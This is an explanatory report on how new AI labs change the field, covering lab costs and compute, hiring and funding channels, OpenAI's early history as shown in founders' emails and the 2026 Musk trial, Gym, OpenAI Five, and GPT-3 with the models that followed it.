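# How New AI Labs Change the Course of AI Research

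## What is a new AI lab, and how could it change the field?

An AI lab is an organisation that researches artificial intelligence and trains its own models. It may be a company, a nonprofit or a division of a larger firm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a standalone company. A business that builds products on somebody else's model is not a lab in this sense.

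When a new lab (an entrant) appears, the labs already in the field (the incumbents) may change what they study, what they publish, which tests they compete on and how fast they move. University researchers may change course too. OpenAI is the example most people have in mind. Listing what happened in AI after 2015 is much easier than working out how much of it happened because of OpenAI, since some of it would have happened anyway, at Google or elsewhere, perhaps a little later.

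### What a lab does and what it needs

A lab's main product is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data from billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model. One method is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. For example, the model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

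Between releases, researchers spend much of their time on experiments. They change the data, the method or the size of the model, then score the results on benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models. Scaling means improving models with more computation, data and parameters. It has attracted so much money because its gains follow measurable patterns, so a lab can use small training runs to forecast what a large one will achieve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, once attributed about two-thirds of a decade's progress in language models to scaling. That estimate is now old, and since early 2025 more of the gains have come from the later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

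A lab's largest cost is compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Epoch AI could break down the 2025 spending of three labs: Anthropic and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute for research and training made up between 42% and 59% of each lab's spending. Staff made up 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. The Anthropic figures rest on press reports, while those for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market filings. At OpenAI in 2024, most research compute went on experiments that never became a released model, so the price of one finished training run is a poor guide to what a lab costs.

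Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, now require enormous computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and probably the smallest user of the five labs in that estimate, had about 615,000. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, so a new lab can start without its own data centre if it has funding to rent computing power.

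The cost of running a leading AI lab has risen fast. In 2015 OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, and the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in its first few years (Fortune, 2015). Anthropic's first funding round, announced in May 2021, raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate the entire first round would last a little over a day. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went on running Claude for users, according to an estimate reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The company cannot easily back out of its spending commitments, because 70% of its $630 billion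 in long-term computing contracts is non-cancellable, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

Data come largely from the internet, though cleaning and labelling them takes a lot of human work. Labs spend less on researchers than on chips, but researchers are harder to replace. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority wrote in its 2024 merger decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, that the development team is "at the core of any business" of this kind, because the technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people keep developing it.

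### Five channels of influence

A new lab can affect the field by hiring people away from established labs. Few researchers have trained a very large model, so a new lab that wants experienced staff mostly has to take them from those labs. These hires bring practical knowledge that isn't in any paper, and their old lab loses the work they would have done next. Anthropic's founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, came from OpenAI along with at least nine colleagues, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

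A new lab can also show that an approach works, even if it keeps the details private. After that, a research director's request for a hundred times more compute looks like catching up, when it would previously have been a gamble. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed that scaling worked by performing many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do.

A lab influences others more when it publishes its work, because they don't have to rediscover it. It may publish its methods or release open weights, the trained model's parameters, which let others run and modify the model. Some labs also release the data and code behind it. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, anyone with enough chips could run it, alter it and use its answers to train other models. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and it can take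 very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it spreads the frontier's abilities more than it advances them.

Rivals may respond to the entrant by copying its product, releasing their own work sooner, reorganising, or no longer publishing results that would help it. For example, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI division, Google Brain, in April 2023 as part of its effort to answer ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than five months before. If arriving before rivals brings a reward, such as customers or prestige, the labs are in a race, and each lab's speed depends partly on how fast it believes the others are moving.

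Finally, a new lab can affect funding across the field. Investors who have watched one lab succeed will back others, and some of the money also goes to incumbents and chip makers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever set up in 2024, raised more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*.

These channels may have opposite effects on the field. Hiring by itself only moves researchers between employers, and it may slow the field if it breaks up a team that worked well or divides scarce chips among more organisations. Money can expand the field, but only as fast as chip production and the supply of trained people allow. The channels also start at different times. Hiring and some fundraising begin the day a lab opens, while demonstration and publication must wait until it has results.

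### Founding and arrival

A lab's founding is the date people set it up, and its arrival is the later date of its first result that rivals had to answer. The table gives both dates for six labs, including the French lab Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

| Lab | Founding | Arrival | Result that marks the arrival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | November 2010 | December 2013 | A system that learned Atari video games from the screen image | 3 years 1 month |
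| OpenAI | December 2015 | June 2020 | GPT-3 | 4 years 6 months |
| Anthropic | January 2021 | March 2024 | Claude 3, which outscored OpenAI's GPT-4 on many benchmarks | 3 years 2 months |
| xAI | March 2023 | February 2025 | Grok 3, level with the leading models on several benchmarks | 1 year 11 months |
| Mistral | April 2023 | September 2023 | Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model that outscored larger ones | 5 months |
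| DeepSeek | July 2023 | January 2025 | R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers | 1 year 6 months |

The founding dates are fairly reliable. OpenAI (2015) announced its creation on 11 December of that year. Anthropic gives only "the beginning of 2021", so this report uses January.

The arrival dates depend on a judgement about which results rivals had to answer. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly because of the Atari work, which was a very direct response. A stricter standard might put DeepMind's arrival at March 2016, when its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. That would make the lag five years and four months. For OpenAI, the alternative is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly seven years after the lab was founded. DeepSeek's date could be earlier, in May 2024, when its V2 model set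 off price cuts among Chinese competitors.

The dates in the table give a median lag of two and a half years, so anyone who looks for a lab's effect in the first year or two after its founding will mostly find the effects of hiring.

The three older labs each took more than three years to arrive, while the three from 2023 each took less than two. The later labs were surely faster partly because they had an approach to follow. By 2023 GPT-3 and ChatGPT had shown what to build, and a lab with money could rent the chips to build it. But the table exaggerates the speed-up, because it can include only the 2023 labs that arrived quickly. A lab that opened in the spring of 2023 and took as long as OpenAI did would not arrive until the autumn of 2027.

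### Why cause is hard to establish

People found labs when a field already looks promising. OpenAI began three years after AlexNet, a neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks, and almost two years after Google paid a reported $400 million to $650 million for DeepMind. The money and talent that made OpenAI possible were already moving towards AI. The three labs of 2023 are a clearer example, since they all started between four and eight months after ChatGPT. If research on language models grew quickly in the following two years, ChatGPT is a likely cause of both the growth and the labs. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the growth to the labs.

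Histories that divide the field into periods at famous releases have the same problem. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) begins new epochs with GPT-3 in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. This chronology is usable, but it gives no way to distinguish what a release caused from what would have happened anyway.

Making that separation requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had founded the lab. The lab's effect is the difference between that history and the real one, but we can observe only the real one. For example, if another lab would have trained a model similar to GPT-3 by the middle of 2021, then OpenAI's contribution through GPT-3 was a one-year head start, plus whatever followed from the extra year. If nobody else would have tried before 2024, the head start was about four years. In both cases, we would observe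 the same facts, that OpenAI published first and others followed.

Judging a lab's effect by its people raises the same problem as judging it by its results. Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, came from Google, as Fortune noted at the time. Without OpenAI, he would presumably have gone on doing research at Google or another lab, and might have pursued much the same ideas with more chips. Crediting OpenAI with everything its staff achieved assumes that they would otherwise have achieved nothing.

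The last difficulty is that people forget the labs that failed. All six labs in the table made rivals respond, but they were included because they did. Any estimate of the average effect of founding a lab also has to include the labs that raised a great deal of money and changed little.

Inflection, for example, trained its own models and ran Pi, a chatbot it designed for emotional intelligence. *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* (Robison, 2024) put the company's value at $4 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its co-founders and most of its 70 employees, and agreed to pay the company $650 million, largely to license its software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024).

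The British regulator, the CMA, then had to assess what the market would lose if Inflection stopped competing, which is close to asking how the market would have developed without it. The CMA examined internal documents from both companies and took evidence from competitors and potential customers. Such direct evidence on this question is rare. The CMA found that Pi was broadly comparable to many rivals in general intelligence and accuracy, but had a very small share of use and had failed to increase it. Competitors did not regard Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious constraint on them, and they could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if users came to value them. So a lab can build a competitive model and still leave its rivals' plans much as they were. The inquiry concerned competition between products and did not establish whether Inflection's researchers influenced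 other labs' science.

Adept, which built systems to carry out written instructions on a computer, had a similar outcome three months later. It had raised over $410 million at a valuation above $1 billion when Amazon hired its chief executive, several other co-founders and part of the team, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). A letter from Senator Wyden's office to the US competition authorities cited a report that close to 66% of the staff had moved. In August 2024, Google hired the co-founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a similar deal.

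Not all of these should be scored as zero. The CMA judged that Microsoft's deal let the Inflection team continue its product plans inside Microsoft, so any results would count as Microsoft's work rather than Inflection's. A lab can also be bought by a larger company before it does the work that makes it famous, as DeepMind was when Google acquired it two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

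## What did OpenAI's founding change in its first years?

Between 2015 and 2019, OpenAI changed the rest of the field less than its later fame suggests. Researchers widely adopted one of its software toolkits, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Most of its other research resembled work being done at the same time at DeepMind and Google, some of which had started earlier. The bigger change was inside OpenAI, whose leaders decided they needed far more computing power than donations could buy.

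OpenAI's first years are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, sued it in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails that were released through the court and on OpenAI's blog. The emails are a selection, and both sides had reason to publish the ones that helped their case.

### Why the founders started it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what a successful startup pays.

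Musk was worried about DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. In February 2016 he wrote that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Musk had proposed calling the new lab Freemind, as a contrast to DeepMind, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

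Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI's founding traced back to Google co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist", Fortune (2026) reported. If the lab grew out of a personal quarrel, it might easily never have existed, and no one else would necessarily have founded one like it. But Altman had his own reasons, and in the emails he was the one who proposed the project. Both men were reacting to Google and to DeepMind, the lab it had bought, so OpenAI and whatever it went on to cause were partly effects of an earlier new lab.

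The $1 billion pledge was also a response to Google and Facebook. Brockman's draft announcement apparently gave a figure of $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to those companies, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He contributed $38 million over the first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The pledge was mainly useful for recruiting, and Musk wrote that attracting top talent was the whole point of the announcement.

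### The contest for researchers

Hours before OpenAI's launch on 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He added that DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. His information was second-hand, and it's unclear how many of those offers DeepMind made. OpenAI responded the day after the launch by raising every founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asking each of them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers.

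In February 2016 Brockman set out what OpenAI was paying and what he knew of its rivals' pay. The figures are annual.

| Employer | Who | Pay or offer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founding team | $275,000, plus a small share in YC's startups |
| OpenAI | New hires | $175,000, plus a target bonus of $125,000 |
| DeepMind | "John", presumably the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman | Offer of $250,000 in total, perhaps negotiable to $300,000 |
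| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook | "Wojciech", presumably the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba | Verbal offer of about $1.25 million |
| Apple | Researchers in general | $550,000, plus stock |

OpenAI offered less than the best-paid researchers could get at Google or Facebook, though YC stock narrowed the gap. The founders' stock was worth roughly another $260,000 at the exchange rate Brockman used for new hires. OpenAI did not cause the high pay for AI researchers, because Google and Facebook were already offering it. But it may have pushed some individual offers up. Brockman didn't date the offers, and Facebook may have made its largest one because it knew about OpenAI.

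The lab, which had about 40 people at the start of 2017, was also too small to leave its rivals short of researchers. A year later, Google submitted 83 papers to ICLR, a leading conference on neural networks, while the universities next in the ranking submitted 20 to 30 each. Not every hire stayed at OpenAI. Goodfellow, whom Brockman called the best person at Google Brain, joined in 2016 and was back at Google by January 2018. Brockman wrote that month that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

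Losing Sutskever probably hurt Google more than those numbers show, but much of OpenAI's early reputation came from work he and others had already done elsewhere. In January 2018 Brockman listed ten of the field's main achievements of the previous five years for Musk. OpenAI had produced one of them, a bot for the video game Dota 2. Three more were the earlier work of people who had since joined it. DeepMind had produced three. Brockman was trying to put OpenAI's record in a good light, so his list probably doesn't understate what OpenAI had achieved.

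### Gym and Universe

OpenAI's most widely used product of these years was Gym, a free toolkit for reinforcement learning released in 2016. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot. Researchers had often needed to adapt their code to each environment. Gym gave all its environments the same interface, in which the agent sends an action and gets back an observation, a reward, a signal for whether the attempt is over, and diagnostic information. Researchers could try an algorithm on many tasks with few changes.

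*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) built on earlier collections of tests for learning programs and credited them. One was the Arcade Learning Environment, which had turned Atari games into such a test by 2013. Gym was meant to combine the best parts of these collections in a package that was as convenient as possible.

OpenAI's Gym became widely used. By October 2022, users had installed it more than 43 million times, more than 32,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used it, and over 4,500 papers and other works had cited it, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that now maintains the software. The citations are better evidence of influence than the installs, because automated systems can install a package repeatedly. Outside researchers also treated Gym as a basic tool. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems,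 a Survey* (2020) called no discussion of experimental work in the field complete without it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) described it as the de facto standard.

DeepMind had made Atari games a central test of reinforcement learning well before Gym, but it published its own general interface, dm_env, only in 2019. Somebody else would probably have supplied a standard eventually. But researchers had been publishing shared software for reinforcement learning experiments since at least 2009, and none of it had caught on to the same degree. Gym therefore looks like a real contribution that took OpenAI little effort. OpenAI put few resources into it after the release and had stopped maintaining it by late 2020. Volunteers took over in early 2021 and, by their own account, did more development in under two years than OpenAI had in five.

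Universe, released in December 2016, was much more ambitious but had much less effect. It let an agent use ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen and sending keystrokes and mouse movements. The first release had over 1,000 environments, including browser games and web pages, and a few hundred of them gave the agent rewards. Clark (2016), who then worked at OpenAI, wrote in the newsletter *Import AI* that he hoped Universe would advance the field as great datasets had done elsewhere in AI. OpenAI later deprecated Universe and pointed users to Retro, a narrower library of games.

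Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who worked on web-browsing agents for Universe, called the project "way too early" in an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*. He explained that it failed because an untrained agent pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents work because developers build them on language models, which have already learned a great deal.

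Other labs were opening similar platforms. Microsoft had released one based on a game world in July 2016, and DeepMind released its 3D environment, DeepMind Lab, two days before Universe, as Scientific American reported. NIPS opened that same week, and OpenAI and DeepMind would both have wanted something to show there, so the close timing may not mean they were racing. DeepMind had also built its platform for its own research first.

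### Dota 2 and robotics

In the game Dota 2, two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, each seeing only part of the map. OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, mostly by having it play against itself, with its current version as the opponent in 80% of games and an older version in the rest. Its training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can change the program's behaviour. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

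*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also reported the limits of the result. The program played with 17 of the game's 117 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

The team chose Dota because it seemed out of reach, and they expected to need new algorithms. Their most important finding, which surprised them, was that they mainly needed more scale (OpenAI, 2019). The program lost to professionals in August 2018. The version that won eight months later had used eight times as much training compute, and it beat the earlier version in 99.9% of games.

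The field would probably have learned this at about the same time without OpenAI. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion in 2016 with deep reinforcement learning, and that November Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, announced DeepMind's work on a comparable strategy game. OpenAI had no notable Dota result until August 2017. Berner and colleagues put their model at 20 times the size of AlphaGo, but added that other projects, including the one on StarCraft, had recently matched or slightly exceeded the scale of theirs. OpenAI was first to beat world champions at a major video game, but DeepMind was close behind on a game of similar difficulty, and its program had beaten strong professionals in private matches.

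PPO had the clearer influence on other labs. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" to train simulated bodies to run and jump, and that DeepMind's papers acknowledged this. Developers also added PPO to the standard reinforcement learning libraries, and labs later used it to train chatbots on human ratings. But PPO refined a method that Schulman had published in 2015 with colleagues at Berkeley. If Schulman had taken the job that DeepMind apparently offered him, he might have developed something very like PPO there.

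OpenAI's robotics work had less lasting effect than Gym. OpenAI used its Dota training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block, first in simulation and then on a real hand. A harder goal, solving a Rubik's cube, was repeatedly delayed. In July 2017 Sutskever expected the physical hand to manage it by September, and in December 2018 Altman was still promising a demonstration for the next quarter. One method, hindsight experience replay, outlasted the project and is useful to specialists. It lets a program learn from a failed attempt by treating whatever it did achieve as the goal, and Towers and colleagues note that a current robotics library still supports it.

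Karpathy now regards the emphasis on games as "a misstep" that early OpenAI adopted from the rest of the field, where DeepMind's 2013 Atari results had made games popular. That judgement seems too harsh on reinforcement learning, which labs now rely on to train their best models, but he is persuasive that OpenAI was following the field. OpenAI joined the most popular research programme of the time and gave it better tools.

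### The first GPT models

Language was not an early priority for OpenAI. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that AI researchers were "doing pretty badly with language right now". In his December 2018 update to Musk, Altman discussed Dota first, then the robotic hand, then language, where he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. OpenAI had released the first GPT in June 2018, and it released the much larger GPT-2 in February 2019.

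In language research, OpenAI's main rival was Google's language researchers, not DeepMind. GPT depended on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and several groups were already pretraining models on text before adapting them to particular tasks. OpenAI was early to combine the two. Google responded quickly, releasing another pretrained transformer, BERT, in October 2018. It made one version the same size as GPT to allow a direct comparison. BERT did better on the standard tests of language understanding, and for the next year or so many more researchers built on it than on GPT. If influence means setting other researchers' agendas, Google was ahead in language until GPT-3.

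### Why the nonprofit needed investors

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI needed more hardware. Extra chips had once let a lab run more experiments but not much bigger ones, so a university group could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, and Sutskever believed that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. The smallest cluster needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

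OpenAI had about 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 and Facebook's AI lab 15,000 to 20,000. Expanding to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million a year in running costs, which a few rich donors could afford. But they could not easily cover the growth Sutskever expected after that. He thought hardware spending would have to rise exponentially, and that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most work, might take up to $10 billion in hardware.

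Nine days after that estimate, Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI remain a nonprofit through the end of 2017 and become a for-profit company in 2018. The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the board. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that these terms could give him absolute power over AGI, the outcome they had founded OpenAI to prevent at DeepMind. Musk replied that he would stop funding the lab until they committed to staying, and the founders kept the nonprofit for the time being.

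They then looked for other funding. Sutskever and Brockman thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. They considered selling a cryptocurrency but dropped the idea. In January 2018, Karpathy, who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, pointed out that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, not including compute. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding it with car profits. Musk agreed that no other plan could compete with Google, and left OpenAI's board the next month.

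Altman's solution was the capped-profit company, which OpenAI announced in March 2019. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the limit belonged to the original nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

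OpenAI publicly explained that it needed billions of dollars for compute and staff and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. The emails largely support this explanation, since Sutskever was privately making the case for compute 21 months earlier. Money for the people involved was also a motive. OpenAI was losing staff over pay, a problem it could fix by offering shares, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their September letter that the prospect of financial returns had influenced their decisions in the talks.

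OpenAI set out to be free of financial pressure, but within two years competition with Google had convinced its founders that they couldn't stay relevant without investors. This happened well before OpenAI changed Google. Other labs that wanted to train the largest models would face the same costs.

### Microsoft changes its mind

In 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million over three years, and wanted OpenAI to promote its products in return. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the company had treated the arrangement as a loss leader with some marketing value (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

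Microsoft did not yet see OpenAI as a source of important research. About a year and a half before Microsoft invested, Nadella told colleagues he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft get ahead. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, mainly feared that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to TechCentral.ie. By then the lab was two years old and had released Gym and its first Dota bot.

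In 2019 Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email titled "thoughts on OpenAI". In it he admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of the work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). He began to take the labs seriously once they used their infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one such model, and Scott judged that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

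Nadella replied, copying in the chief financial officer, that this was "why I want us to do this", which suggests he already favoured a deal. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in July 2019.

Scott was "very, very worried" about the gap between Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI offered a way to close it. OpenAI had researchers who knew how to train large models, it needed a great deal of compute, and since March it had been able to sell a stake. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have been behind Google and would probably have spent heavily on its own researchers or on another lab, either of which would likely have taken longer. Microsoft and OpenAI built their first joint AI supercomputer within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, according to GeekWire.

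This was the first time that OpenAI clearly changed what a large incumbent did, and it came three years and seven months after the founding. DeepMind's earlier reactions were smaller and harder to interpret. Brockman claimed in 2018 that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder", but this was a rival's guess about his motive, and companies had other reasons to set up such a group. Google also rented computing power to OpenAI, which it might have been less willing to do if it had considered OpenAI a serious threat. OpenAI Five trained on Google's cloud, and in December 2018 Altman was working on a deal to move to Microsoft.

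### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission by taking billions of dollars from Microsoft and creating a for-profit arm. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It also said that Musk had known about the plans and sued because he could not control the company.

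Many of the founders' emails were already public before the trial. Its main addition to the history of the field was Microsoft's side, especially how doubtful its executives had been about a lab they later backed with $13 billion. The trial also produced sworn accounts of the 2017 dispute. Brockman testified that Musk had not wanted Hassabis to become the "Dictator of AGI", and that he himself had come to feel the same way about Musk, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman said one reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions.

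These accounts agree with the emails on the main point, that the founders feared a single winner. They are less reliable about who betrayed whom, because the witnesses were describing events from nearly a decade earlier and had a lot of money at stake. Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Musk had founded a competitor, xAI.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. A lawyer told Axios (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*) that the case also left open how freely a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal.

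## How did GPT-3 and ChatGPT redirect other researchers?

OpenAI's GPT-3 persuaded other labs to train very large language models, and ChatGPT led Google to reorganise its AI research around competing with OpenAI. The effect on university researchers is harder to isolate, since Google's BERT had already led many of them to work on language models. OpenAI mainly changed which models they studied and how they used them.

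### The scaling laws

GPT-3 was a bet that language models would keep improving as they got bigger and trained on more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) provided the best evidence for this. The paper measured a language model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next word of a text. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the word that comes next.

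Kaplan's team varied the number of parameters (N), the amount of training text (D) and the compute. The loss (L) fell as a power law in each of them, provided that the others weren't holding the model back. For parameters and text, the relations were:

L ∝ N^(−0.076) and L ∝ D^(−0.095)

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text lowers it by about 6%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these are small returns for twice the effort. The returns were very regular, however. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's depth or width hardly mattered within a wide range.

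The team also worked out how to use a fixed amount of compute. Larger models learned more from each word, so it seemed best to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and stop well before its loss levelled off. Under this plan, a lab with ten times the compute would make its model about 5.4 times bigger and use less than twice as much text.

Hestness and colleagues had reported predictable scaling across several kinds of task in 2017, before OpenAI did. But *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Kaplan's team at OpenAI with the first systematic account of it for language models, and with rules for dividing compute between model size and data.

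### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the first formula predicts a loss about 30% lower for that increase. A research director deciding whether to pay for the model would want to know what it would be able to do, but nobody could tell that from the predicted loss.

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. Because the amount of text was fixed and the design almost unchanged, any difference between the eight models came mostly from their size.

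The main tests of GPT-3 used in-context learning, in which the prompt contained a task and sometimes a few worked examples, and the model had to answer without further training. Until then, researchers had usually adapted a pretrained model to each task by training it again on thousands of examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose fastest when the prompt included several examples. GPT-3 beat systems trained specifically for the task in some cases, but not in others, including the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE.

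*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that these abilities had come merely from more parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue with much larger models.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimated that GPT-3 cost $12 million in compute for the final training run and $49 million in total, including experiments and failed attempts. Suppose a director at another lab had given a project like this a one-in-five chance of working. The expected cost of one success would be $245 million. If GPT-3 raised that chance to four in five, the expected cost would fall to about $61 million, before any improvement in chips or methods. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how much a demonstration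 can be worth to rivals.

Followers also paid less than OpenAI had. When Meta built a model the size of GPT-3, the compute cost about $6 million, and the core team had 11 people, compared with 25 at OpenAI. Much of this saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which were up to six times as efficient, some came from better public software, and only part came from OpenAI's example.

### Who followed, and when

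Cottier looked for models that had the same basic design and purpose as GPT-3 and took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The table lists eight of them, with estimates of when each finished training. Months are counted from May 2020, when the GPT-3 paper came out.

| Model | Developer | Trained by about | Months after GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
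| HyperClova | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | Perhaps as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | 14 | Better |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | September 2021 | 16 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | 18 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | Similar |
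| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | 26 | Similar |

Most of these developers made a larger model, or one for another language, rather than an exact copy of GPT-3. This was more useful to them and easier to publish as new work. Meta published the only finished attempt at a close replica, OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier has since written that he probably wouldn't class it as a successful replication if he redid the study. By that standard, nobody had replicated GPT-3 in two years, although several labs had surpassed it.

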